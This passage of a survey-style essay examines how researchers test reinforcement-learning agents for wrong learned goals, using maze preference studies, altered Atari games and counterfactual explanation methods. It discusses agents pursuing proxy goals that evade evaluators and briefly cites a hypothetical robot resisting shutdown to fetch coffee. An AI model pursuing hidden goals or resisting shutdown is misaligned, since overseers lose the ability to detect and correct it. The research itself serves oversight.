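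These results assume an ideal agent, which acts optimally, or departs from optimal behaviour in a known way, in every environment the tester chooses. A trained network may make mistakes in an unfamiliar maze for reasons unrelated to its goal. Even with an ideal agent, no experiment can rule out that it is indifferent to everything, since any behaviour is optimal for an agent with no preferences.

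The agent's beliefs are a further source of uncertainty. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how each has affected blood pressure and outcomes so far. Some patients then start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two internal models of the disease fit all the earlier data equally well. In one, the first treatment succeeds for 20 per cent of these patients and the second for 80 per cent. In the other, the first succeeds for 80 per cent and the second for 40 per cent. The AI's goal is known and never changes, but nobody can tell from its past behaviour which treatment it will choose for these patients.

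Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can sometimes rule out a choice, and that this is easier when the changed condition was already common in training. This is a reason to change the environment as little as possible. In the Pac-Man example, a pill collector that has never seen a closed chamber may not recognise that the ghost is harmless, and would then go left.

### 276 choices between two objects

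Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, applies the procedure on a large scale. Its agents move through 8 by 8 mazes and receive a reward of 1 for reaching a goal object, losing 0.1 for every other step. The object is a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring, which makes 12 possible goals. The researchers trained one agent on each goal. They then trained eight copies of each agent on a second goal, one copy for each of the eight red or black objects, which gave 96 more agents. None of the 108 agents met two objects in the same maze during training.

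For the tests, the researchers added the colour green and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair. The researchers recorded how often the agent reached each object first, and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

Training did nothing to make the agents choose consistently between objects, so their choices might have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. The difference between two scores sets the odds of choosing one object over the other. This model is demanding because an agent that chooses A over B and B over C, each with odds of 3 to 1, must choose A over C with odds of 9 to 1. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. They did this for all 108 agents and for 190 others, most of which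 had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This figure excludes near-ties, in which the two objects were less than 10 percentage points apart. The agents' preferences were therefore coherent enough that scores inferred from some choices could predict others. Those who defend describing agents as having goals ask for this kind of evidence, although it does not show that the network contains anything like a list of scores.

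Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. But this depended on the training object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things. One trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

Early goals also persisted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature brought any reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and limited the preference for the new one. For example, an agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than one that trained only on the red cross. In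 such cases, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

An evaluator looking only at training scores could have missed all this. Scores often dropped when the goal changed but quickly recovered. In some cases they didn't drop at all, because the agent was already pursuing a feature of the new goal.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients, which predicts an agent's preferences from the list of goals it trained on. In place of a network with 4.8 million parameters, it uses ten hidden variables, w, as many as there are colours and shapes. An object with features φ has the value

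v = φ · S w

where S is a table of numbers describing how readily the network learns each feature and how far it confuses one feature with another. In a maze with objects a and b, the probability of reaching a first is

P(a) = exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1)

with the 1 standing for reaching neither.

The method then simulates training in stages. In each stage, it adjusts w to make the simulated agent reach that stage's goal more often, until the goal's value hits a ceiling (about 1.4 in the fitted model). Each stage starts with the values from the end of the previous one. The table S, the ceiling and the starting value of w total 57 numbers, which are the same for all 298 agents.

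A simplified case shows why this produces the observed effects. Suppose the network learns all features equally easily, never confuses them, and starts with every value at zero. Training on a red cross has to raise "red" and "cross" to a total of 1.4, so each gets 0.7. If the agent has already trained on a red diamond, "red" starts the second stage at 0.7, so training has to add only another 0.7, split equally between the two features.

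| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The value of "diamond" persists in the second row because training on a red cross doesn't lower it. "Red" gets stronger, "cross" gets half the value it would otherwise have had, and swapping the stages swaps the values of the two shapes. In the full model, features the network learns more easily get a larger share. The fitted strengths are 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds, which is consistent with the different preferences of the red-cross and red-diamond agents.

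The model correctly predicted which object an agent preferred 87.71 per cent of the time, against 77.28 per cent for a version that considered only the last stage of training. Both figures come from the agents that the researchers used to fit the model, but its error hardly rose when they held out a quarter of the training histories. It also worked reasonably well when they fitted it to agents with one stage of training and tested it on agents with two. Its accuracy fell to 79.03 per cent when they ignored the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well overall, so order effects are real but account for little of the variation.

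Testers can use this method to draw up the list of rival goals. If a developer discloses that an agent once trained on blue diamonds, "go to blue diamonds" belongs on the list, however well the agent does on its latest task. A tester who doesn't have the agent's training history can't use the method.

### Colour in one maze, shape in another

Shape was important in these mazes, which seems to conflict with the earlier preference for a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that this earlier preference depended largely on which colour grid an agent used. That ambiguity could hardly arise for Brown and Young, because their red and blue goals each appeared in only one grid. The two teams also used different networks and shapes. I would not draw a general rule about colour and shape from either study.

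The 2023 study also shows the risk of relying on a single comparison, since each line colour it tested could have led to a different conclusion. The test with a red line suggests a preference for colour, while the test with a green line suggests that many agents prefer shape. When the line was blue and the gem was still yellow, some agents lost competence, probably because they were looking for red or green and could not see the line.

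Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, although the earlier study had shown that preferences can change with the seed. This should have little effect on their averages over dozens of training histories, but it makes their individual examples less reliable. With a different seed, an agent trained on a red diamond might prefer diamonds.

### Making Atari games easier

An agent playing an arcade game can rely on many more things than two objects. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 variations on 16 Atari games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe a larger version with more than 224 variations on over 33 games. Because the games' source code is not public, they create the variations by overwriting values in a game's memory as it runs.

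Most of the variations are simplifications, which Blüml and colleagues define as changes under which people do at least as well as before. They argue that making a game easier is a fairer test than making it harder. An agent that does worse in a harder game may have learned the right task but found the new version difficult, as a person would. If an agent does worse in an easier game, difficulty can't be the explanation.

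Agents trained with six algorithms played 17 games and 32 variations, without any further training. All six did worse overall in the altered games. IMPALA held up best and still averaged above expert human players, but it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games that people also played. The table gives some typical scores for IMPALA and PPO, another widely used algorithm, with the original game first and the altered one second.

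| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo, without monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest, without enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Freeway, with all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing, with the player in red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Pong, with an opponent that often stands still | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
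| Ms. Pac-Man, with a different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

The human scores come from an online study in which the researchers recruited 160 people and analysed the 128 who finished, kept playing and had no technical trouble. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in BankHeist, where the change added police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. By the researchers' definition, those two changes were not simplifications for these players. The researchers suggest that people playing Ms. Pac-Man may have been tired or may have learned a safe route that the new maze lacked. The second explanation would mean that people also rely on shortcuts.

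The comparison favours people in several ways. They could go on learning during the altered game, while the agents' networks were fixed. They always played the altered version last, after up to half an hour of practice. The instruction page reproduced for Freeway even says that all the cars have stopped. Most of the people were also beginners, and their score of 460 points in Kangaroo left plenty of room to improve. These advantages don't explain why an agent that scored 13,525 points should fall to zero once the danger is gone. But they do make the study better evidence that the games got easier than that people and agents reason differently.

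Scores can also change because a modified game awards different numbers of points. In a variation of Asterix that replaces the hero with Obelix, even a random player's score rose from 219 to 2,063, so larger rewards partly explain why IMPALA's score rose from 3,543 to 240,218. Blüml and colleagues subtract the random player's score before they calculate a gain or loss, but this does not fully correct for the larger rewards.

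Agents given a description of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels generally lost less performance. SCoBots, which use decision trees on such descriptions, lost about 20 per cent overall and less than 30 per cent on 9 of the 15 games. The advantage was clearest when a game's appearance changed. When the player and ball in Breakout turned red, the ordinary PPO agent fell from 391 points to 4, while one object-based agent went from 259 to 256. The advantage was less consistent when the rules changed, and several object-based agents also scored zero in Seaquest once the enemies were removed.

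### What a lower score leaves open

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts and have learned "misaligned" policies. The first claim is well supported, because an agent whose score collapses after a change that makes the game easier for people must have depended on something the change removed. The second claim needs more evidence. The 2024 *HackAtari* paper treats shortcut learning in reinforcement learning as the same thing as goal misgeneralisation, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish a shortcut in what an agent pursues from a shortcut in its policy, and either can cause the same drop in score.

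The failure in Pong is probably a loss of competence. The agents use the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball will be, so they miss more balls when the opponent stands still. They could still have the right goal, returning the ball, but an unreliable way of achieving it.

Kangaroo is more ambiguous. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey while monkeys attack her. Blüml and colleagues remark that agents put killing enemies before rescuing the joey, which suggests a wrong goal. An agent that hunts monkeys would score nothing when there are none, but so would an agent that gets stuck because the screen looks unfamiliar. A third possibility is that the reward was wrong. The game awards points for punching monkeys, so even if the designers wanted a rescue, an agent that prefers to punch monkeys has learned to do what it was rewarded for.

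A recording of the agent's movements would help more than its score. Waiting where the monkeys used to appear and punching the air would suggest that the agent has a goal of punching monkeys, while walking into a wall would suggest lost competence. A better test would keep a few monkeys on one side of the screen and leave an open route to the joey on the other. This could show which the agent prefers while keeping the game familiar.

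Total scores can be hard to interpret, as the Freeway results show. With the cars stopped in the road, PPO's agent made about 8 crossings and IMPALA's made 35. When the cars were stopped at the edge instead, PPO's agent made 39 and IMPALA's made 11. Neither "cross the road" nor "avoid cars" predicts this reversal, so the scores probably depend as much on what each agent recognises as on its goal.

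The maze studies handled this better because they measured competence separately from preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek plotted each agent's preference against the number of steps it took to reach any object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. An agent that reaches the wrong object in 4 steps has a different goal, whereas one that takes 90 is navigating little better than a random agent, so its apparent preference is little evidence of a goal.

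### Goals that nobody has listed

Bayes' rule distributes probability only among the goals on the list. Suppose the ghosts in the Pac-Man example are all red, and the agent has learned to avoid anything red, a goal that isn't on the list. It goes left in every chamber maze, and each result makes the tester more confident that it avoids ghosts. Testing with a blue ghost would reveal the mistake, but only a tester who already suspected that colour mattered would think to try it.

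Sometimes the tester can name a rival goal but cannot easily build a situation that separates it from the intended one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that learns to label code from examples whose labels are always correct. The agent may learn to give the correct label or the label that a human engineer would give. These goals differ only on code that the engineer would mislabel. To tell them apart, the tester needs such code and an independent way of knowing the correct label, which is hardest to get when the agent is better at labelling than its testers.

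One reply is that a tester doesn't have to suspect anything in particular, because a broad set of variations can uncover problems that nobody had thought of. For instance, moving the shields in Space Invaders three pixels to the right, a change that people often don't notice, cut one agent's score from 4,173 to 475. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested 512 agents on 11 pairs of objects and then searched the results for oddities. They found one agent that did worse than random movement when both objects were lines of a single primary colour, which they had not set out to look for.

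I think this reply is right about finding failures, but it only partly answers the objection. The Space Invaders result shows that the agent depended on the position of the shields, but not what it was trying to do with them. A set of variations also covers only the features its designers chose to vary. Brown and Young tested every pair of their 24 objects, but the objects differed only in shape and colour. Blüml and colleagues add that as their benchmark becomes popular, developers may produce agents that cope with only its particular changes.

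An explanation of the agent could suggest which goal to test next. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a small grid world where an agent has to get past lava to reach a target. The policy was a human-readable decision tree that only followed the wall and avoided stepping into lava, with no rule for getting around it. The researchers then built mazes with the target and lava in different places to test for misgeneralisation, and a policy retrained on such mazes solved them.

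## Asking what would change the agent's action: counterfactual states

A tester who changes an environment by hand has to guess which change will matter. Counterfactual methods search for the change instead. The search starts from a state s, where the agent takes action a, and another action a′ that someone had expected. It then tries to solve

minimise d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) = a′

where π is the policy and d measures how much two states differ. The solution s′ is the counterfactual state, the nearest situation in which the agent would have taken the expected action. For the Pac-Man detour, it is Huber and colleagues' maze without the ghost.

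Taken literally, the formula allows many pixels to be changed by amounts too small to see, which can switch a network's action but explains nothing to a person. The altered state should also look like something the game could produce, since an agent's reaction to a garbled screen reveals little about how it plays. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) tried an existing method that edits pixels directly, but its pictures were either identical to the originals or covered in visual "snow", so they trained a network to draw the altered states.

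### An agent that could not see its own ship

Olson and colleagues' method needs access to the agent's network, which they split in two. The first part turns a frame of the game into 256 numbers, and the second turns those numbers into a probability for each action. A separate encoder compresses the frame into 16 numbers. Training penalises the encoder whenever another network can predict the agent's action from these 16 numbers, so they come to describe the scene without the details that affect the action. A generator learns to redraw the frame from the 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. Because it has to get the missing details from the probabilities, changing them changes those details and leaves the rest of the picture roughly as it was. To find realistic probabilities, the method shifts a compressed version of the agent's 256 numbers just far enough to favour the alternative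 action a′.

The researchers tested whether these pictures could help people find a fault that didn't show in play. In Space Invaders, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at aliens. The researchers hid the ship from one agent and trained it until it scored about as well as a normal agent. Other faults had been too obvious. An agent that saw only half the screen stayed in that half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers.

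Sixty people who weren't experts in machine learning watched a video of each agent, then guessed which one was faulty and which of four kinds of object it couldn't see. They then studied ten counterfactuals for each agent, with the changes highlighted, and said for each one what the agent seemed to pay attention to. After seeing a chart of their own answers, they guessed again. Half the participants saw generated counterfactuals, and the others saw real frames, each chosen from 25 million as the closest match in which the agent had acted differently.

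| Counterfactuals shown | Picked the faulty agent, before → after | Named the fault, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures | 57% → 90% | 0% → 60% |
| Nearest real frames | 63% → 47% | 0% → 17% |

Someone guessing at random would get both answers right 12.5 per cent of the time. The real frames often differed too much from the original, with many aliens added or the game restarted. Sometimes the ship had also moved, which disguised the fault. The fall from 63 to 47 per cent was not statistically significant, but it led Olson and colleagues to remark that "No explanation is better than a bad explanation". Both groups had the highlights and the chart, so those aids alone can't explain the first group's improvement.

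The clue in the generated pictures was that the faulty agent's ship never moved. This is good evidence about what the agent sees, but the participants had an easier task than someone looking for a hidden objective. They knew that one agent was faulty, had only four possible faults to choose from, and only had to notice which object stayed the same. Huber and colleagues point out that understanding an agent's strategy requires knowing both which objects must change to alter its action and how they must change.

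### GANterfactual-RL: translating between actions

Huber and colleagues also objected that the older method isn't directly trained to make the finished picture one where the agent would choose a′. Their method, GANterfactual-RL, is simpler and needs only a record of which action the agent takes in each state, so it can explain an agent whose network is inaccessible.

The first step is to sort frames by the agent's action. For each action aᵢ, the set

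Aᵢ = {s : π(s) = aᵢ}

contains every frame in which the agent takes that action. The method treats each set as an image domain, a collection of pictures with something in common. Finding a counterfactual then becomes a problem of translation between domains, similar to turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra without altering the background. An existing system called StarGAN can translate between many domains with a single pair of networks. The generator G takes a frame and a target action and draws a new frame. The discriminator D learns both to distinguish real frames from generated ones and to predict the agent's action from a frame.

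Three losses, or penalties, shape the generator:

- The adversarial loss is high when the discriminator can tell that a frame is generated, which pushes the generator towards realistic pictures.
- The classification loss is −log D(a′ | G(s, a′)). It is low when the discriminator predicts the target action from the new frame.
- The reconstruction loss is ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁. It translates the frame to the target action and back again, then adds up the differences from the original. A generator that needlessly rearranged the pills would have trouble restoring them, so this loss discourages irrelevant changes.

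The generator minimises the sum of the three, with the reconstruction loss multiplied by 10.

The agent labels the training frames but does not check the generated ones. The method uses the discriminator's prediction in place of the agent's choice, so a generated frame can have a low classification loss and still fail to change what the agent does. The agent also normally sees four successive frames, which show movement, but the method generates only one. The researchers tested each generated frame by copying it four times, so everything in it appeared to stand still. Both shortcuts plausibly cause some of the failures reported below.

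An ordinary recording of play makes poor training data because consecutive frames are nearly identical, a trained agent tends to repeat a few good routes, and it uses some actions much more than others. Huber and colleagues made 20 per cent of the moves random to reach more varied states, but left out the frames where a random move occurred. They then deleted duplicates and discarded frames from the common actions until every action had the same number of frames. For the fear-ghost agent, whose only reward was for staying alive, this reduced 400,000 frames to 40,580. Without this cleaning, the success rate for an agent trained on the game's own score fell from 59 to 45 per cent.

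### How often the altered pictures work

Huber and colleagues scored the pictures on three main measures. Validity is the share of pictures that make the agent take the target action. Proximity and sparsity describe how little a picture has changed:

proximity = 1 − ‖s − s′‖₁ / (255 × S)

sparsity = 1 − ‖s − s′‖₀ / S

Here S is the number of colour values in the picture, each between 0 and 255. Proximity depends on the total size of the changes, while sparsity is the fraction of values that haven't changed. Higher is better for all three. The table lists the new method's result first and the older method's second.

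| Agent | Validity | Proximity | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, game's own score | 0.59 / 0.28 | 0.997 / 0.992 | 0.73 / 0.33 |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 0.49 / 0.20 | 0.997 / 0.993 | 0.70 / 0.32 |
| Pac-Man, fear-ghost | 0.46 / 0.20 | 0.995 / 0.992 | 0.45 / 0.32 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 0.70 / 0.18 | 0.998 / 0.995 | 0.97 / 0.89 |
| Space Invaders, cannot see its ship | 0.53 / 0.17 | 0.998 / 0.995 | 0.96 / 0.94 |

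The Pac-Man agents had five actions and the Space Invaders agents had six, so an agent acting at random would choose the target action 20 or 17 per cent of the time, respectively. The older method's pictures made the agents choose it only slightly more often. Yet those pictures had helped people find the faulty agent. Huber and colleagues suggest that the pictures didn't need to change the agent's action because the fault was visible in what the method left unchanged.

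Proximity scores barely differ between the methods, because a ghost covers so little of the screen that even removing it hardly changes the total. Proximity may also not match what people want. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study, outside reinforcement learning, in which 20 people chose between counterfactuals. Their choices agreed with a proximity measure in only 63.81 per cent of cases.

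A failed counterfactual gives its reader a false reason for the agent's behaviour. Suppose the generator removes the ghost and the caption says that Pac-Man would now go right, but the real agent would still go left. The reader will conclude that the ghost caused the detour, although the agent's unchanged action is evidence against this, and will have no way to spot the error from the picture. At the validity rates above, roughly half of the new method's Pac-Man pictures would mislead readers in this way. Huber and colleagues expected the older method's pictures to be worse than no explanation, but their user study did not support this.

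The obvious remedy is to run the agent on each picture and discard the failures. This requires only the ability to query the agent, and generating a replacement takes about a hundredth of a second. However, some decisions might then have no explanation, and readers should know how many. Richer images may also be harder to generate convincingly. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied counterfactual methods in reinforcement learning only to simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

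### From "the ghost matters" to "the agent is afraid"

If the counterfactual is valid, the agent really does take the short path once the ghost has gone. Huber and colleagues take this to indicate that the agent is afraid of the ghost. The evidence does show that the ghost affected the decision, at least if nothing else changed. But the average picture for the fear-ghost agent altered 55 per cent of the colour values (a sparsity of 0.45), mostly by tiny amounts. A tester can confirm that the ghost was the cause by editing the game so that only the ghost disappears.

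Avoiding ghosts may not be the agent's goal, since an agent that wants only pills would also avoid a dangerous ghost. The distinction between what affects a decision and what the agent wants is easier to see in Seaquest, a game in which a submarine shoots sharks and rescues divers. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) describes a state where removing half of the oxygen bar makes the agent stay at the surface instead of diving and firing. Oxygen matters to the decision, but few people would conclude that the agent's goal is to have oxygen.

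*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) makes this question more exact by defining intention. Under its definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for it, provided that the other action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still want to start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car is a side effect.

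Removing the ghost nearly guarantees that Pac-Man will be safe on the short path. The agent then takes that path, which suggests that it made the detour to stay safe. But Ward and colleagues' definition of intention deliberately includes means as well as ends. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, even if fetching coffee is its only goal. The test therefore supports the claim that the agent meant to avoid the ghost, but doesn't show why. Inferring intentions from behaviour also assumes that the agent would adapt optimally to the guarantee, which a trained network may not do.

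As in the earlier worked example, the counterfactual slightly favours the explanation that the agent is seeking pills, because an agent whose only goal was to avoid ghosts would have no reason to head for the pill once the ghost was gone.

Other states could separate the two goals more clearly. The ghost could be harmless, as in the maze where it sits in a closed chamber, or Pac-Man could have to give up a pill to stay safe. Suppose the last pill is five steps away and worth 50 points. A ghost guards the only path to it and catches Pac-Man nine times out of ten, but never enters one safe corner. With a discount factor of 0.95, going for the pill is worth 0.1 × 38.7, or about 3.9, to an agent whose only goal is to eat pills, while staying in the corner is worth nothing. If capture comes after five steps, an agent whose goal is to survive, and which values each step alive at 1, gets 20 from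 staying and only about 6 from going.

| State | Wants only pills | Wants only to avoid ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| Original maze | Makes the detour | Makes the detour |
| No ghost | Takes the short path | Has no preference |
| Ghost locked in a chamber beside the pill | Goes to the pill | Keeps away |
| Last pill behind a dangerous ghost, with a safe corner | Goes for the pill | Stays in the corner |
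| Ghost but no pills | Has no reason to move away | Moves away |

An agent may also pursue both goals. The tester can then vary the ghost's chance of catching Pac-Man to find the risk at which the agent stops going for the last pill, much as Amin and Singh's tester adjusts a gamble until the agent switches. An agent that gives up the pill at a 10 per cent risk puts far more weight on safety than one that gives it up at 90 per cent.

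A counterfactual generator is unlikely to produce these states on its own. It searches for the smallest change that alters one action, and a state that separates two goals may require several changes at once. It also learns to generate states from recordings of the agent's play. If those recordings came from CoinRun, where the coin was always beside the right-hand wall, the generator would have no examples of a coin anywhere else and would probably miss the change that reveals the wrong goal. A tester can therefore use a counterfactual to find an object worth investigating, but will still have to design the test that separates the two goals.

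### Changing the goal or the route

An agent's action can have causes that aren't visible on the screen. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, propose counterfactuals that vary the agent's goal, its preference among several objectives, an outside event, or the social expectations it has to follow. The behaviour being explained could also be a plan or a whole policy instead of one action. In their example, a self-driving taxi takes a longer route than its passenger expects. The explanation is that the taxi is going to pick up someone else, and would have taken the shorter route if its goal had been to deliver the current passenger.

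Someone investigating a learned goal would want this kind of answer, but producing it requires an agent whose goal can be set and changed. The taxi's designers gave it a list of goals and know which one is active, while an ordinary Pac-Man network has no such setting. Even for the taxi, the explanation would report the goal the designers selected, and the network might have learned to pursue something else under that label. Gajcin and Dusparic's proposal is conceptual, and they did not test it on users.

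They also criticise the usual idea of a small change. Two chess positions can differ by only a few pieces even though no legal sequence of moves leads from one to the other. Their later method, which they describe in *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023), therefore looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the original state to one where the agent would choose a′. It scores each sequence on three properties:

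- Reachability is the number of actions in the sequence, and fewer is better.
- Fidelity is how likely the agent's own policy would be to take those actions. If an agent prefers blue keys to red ones, an explanation that begins by collecting a red key would misrepresent it.
- Stochastic certainty is how often the agent still chooses a′ at the end of the sequence, since chance events may have changed the situation by then.

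RACCER uses 300 rounds of search to build a tree of possible futures from the original state, then returns the best-scoring state in which the agent chooses the requested action, a′. Every counterfactual it returns is therefore valid. In a small grid world where an agent has to shoot a dragon, all of RACCER's states were possible under the rules, but it found a counterfactual for only 75.4 per cent of requests. In about two thirds of the failures, a well-trained agent would never have taken the requested action. GANterfactual-RL's validity in the same grid world was 0.58, and only 76 per cent of its states were possible.

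In a user study, 121 people saw explanations of two agents, one that preferred cheap routes and another that preferred fast ones. Those who saw RACCER's explanations correctly predicted 76.19 per cent of the agents' actions, against 70.94 per cent for GANterfactual-RL. Participants also chose which agent they would use to keep costs low and which to finish quickly. RACCER's group chose correctly 53.17 per cent of the time and the other group 58.62 per cent, a difference that was not significant. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so participants could often predict what an agent would do without knowing what it preferred.

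RACCER's restriction to reachable states makes sense for advising a user on what to do next. It is a disadvantage when looking for a wrong goal, because the agent may be unable to reach, from its current state, an environment that would distinguish that goal from the intended one. In CoinRun, for instance, no sequence of moves will put the coin somewhere else.

Several other methods also compare courses of action instead of pictures. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts six works that compare an agent's sequence of actions with an alternative. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for alternative sequences with better outcomes in tasks where actions are continuous quantities, such as doses or speeds. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to turn a user's question into code for a different policy, such as a simple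 on-off controller, and then compares the results. These comparisons can show what an agent gains by its choice, but measuring that gain in reward assumes that the agent pursues reward.

### Sentences about fear

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, produce explanations in words. In one example, a robot goes down around a wall when its user expected it to go up. The explanation reads, "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer".

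The sentence comes from extra networks called influence predictors, which train alongside the agent. Each one tracks a single source of reward c, such as the goal or the stairs, and learns an influence U according to

U(s, a) = |r| + γ max U(s′, b)

where r is the reward from source c alone and the maximum runs over the next actions b. This is the usual equation for the value of an action, except that it ignores whether the reward is positive or negative. The result measures how strongly that source bears on a given action. When a user asks why the robot didn't go up, the method simulates both routes and averages each predictor along them. If the stairs have more influence on the upper route, it inserts them into a prepared sentence.

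"Fear" is therefore the researchers' term for a route that passes close to a source of negative reward. That can be useful to know, but it depends on the designers' list of reward sources. A Pac-Man agent rewarded only for pills would have no predictor for ghosts, however carefully it avoided them. In CoinRun, the only predictor would be for the coin, and it would probably learn to assign high value to the end wall instead, as the critic did. The explanation could then describe the agent as heading for the coin when it was only heading right.

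Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked whether the predictors matched the agent by subtracting the negative influences from the positive ones and using the result to predict its actions in a small grid world. The predictions were right 72 per cent of the time overall, and 83 per cent of the time in states where at least one influence was strong. In a more complex game, the combined predictors differed from the agent's own value estimates by only about 3 per cent. This second result is weaker evidence about goals, because an actor can pursue something that its value estimates don't reflect.

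In the user study, 81 participants predicted which of two routes an agent would take past coloured obstacles. Of those who read the written explanations, 85.71 per cent got both predictions right, compared with 55 per cent of those who saw only the agent's choices. The figure was 63.16 per cent for participants shown a map of the agent's values and 66.67 per cent for those shown a comparison of expected rewards, but the advantage over these two groups was not statistically significant. The task also suited the method, because participants mainly needed to know which coloured obstacles were dangerous, and they could read this in the explanations.

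### Showing the world the agent expected

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts how each action will change their surroundings. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) uses one to generate counterfactual states. The user names the action they wanted the agent to take, and the world model predicts the state this action would have led to. A second model, trained on the same experience in reverse order, then works backwards from that result to a state in which the agent would have been likely to take the action. The user sees this counterfactual state beside the real one.

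The researchers trained agents to make coffee in a simple game with fictional recipes, deliberately overtraining them on fixed layouts so that they would fail when the layout changed. They then moved, blocked or removed an object. Seventy people watched the agents fail and had to identify the change from four objects and four descriptions. Those who also saw pictures of the reconstructed states were right 64.86 per cent of the time, compared with 26.52 per cent for the others. The pictures helped most when the researchers had moved an essential object, and 86.49 per cent of the people who saw them found the cause. When the missing object was not essential to the recipe, only 27.03 per cent did, though almost nobody found the cause without the pictures.

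The explanations show what an agent relies on to carry out its task, which helps diagnose capability failures. The participants already knew that the agent was supposed to make coffee, so the study did not test whether they could discover its goal. The procedure also never runs the policy on the reconstructed state. The explanation for an agent that had learned to walk to a particular spot, whatever stood there, could show a stove in its usual place. Singh and colleagues' users would have to move the stove and watch where the agent goes to find out whether it had learned to go to the stove or to the spot.

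## Showing what the agent looks at, expects and typically does

Counterfactual methods alter a situation until the agent acts differently, while other methods describe how the agent handles the situation as it is. Saliency maps mark the parts of the screen that affect a decision, reward decomposition itemises the rewards an agent expects, and behaviour summaries select clips of its play. All of them can help narrow down the agent's possible goals, but viewers can easily infer more from them than they show.

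### How saliency maps work

The simplest saliency map uses a derivative. If f(x) is the network's output for an action and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the saliency of that pixel is

∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

which measures how much the output changes when the pixel gets very slightly brighter. This is quick to compute, but the maps are often hard to interpret. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, explain that changing a picture in the direction of the gradient tends to turn it into something unlike any real frame of the game.

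Greydanus and colleagues blur part of the picture instead. They mix the frame I with a blurred copy A, using a mask M that is strongest at a chosen point and fades with distance:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

If the chosen point is on the ball in Breakout, the blur makes the ball's position less certain. The method then runs the network on both frames and gives the point a score of

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

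where π stands for the numbers the network assigns to the actions before converting them to probabilities. Repeating this at every fifth pixel of an 80 by 80 frame gives a grid of 256 scores, which the method enlarges into a map.

There are many variants of saliency maps. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) includes one that hides parts of the frame behind random masks. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, work backwards from the network's output, tracing each neuron's contribution back to the neurons that fed into it most strongly.

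An agent with an actor and a critic has a separate saliency map for each. Greydanus and colleagues found that the two generally highlighted very different regions. The critic's map could mislead someone looking for a wrong goal, because it may highlight something the actor is not pursuing, as it did with the end wall in CoinRun.

### What a saliency map can reveal

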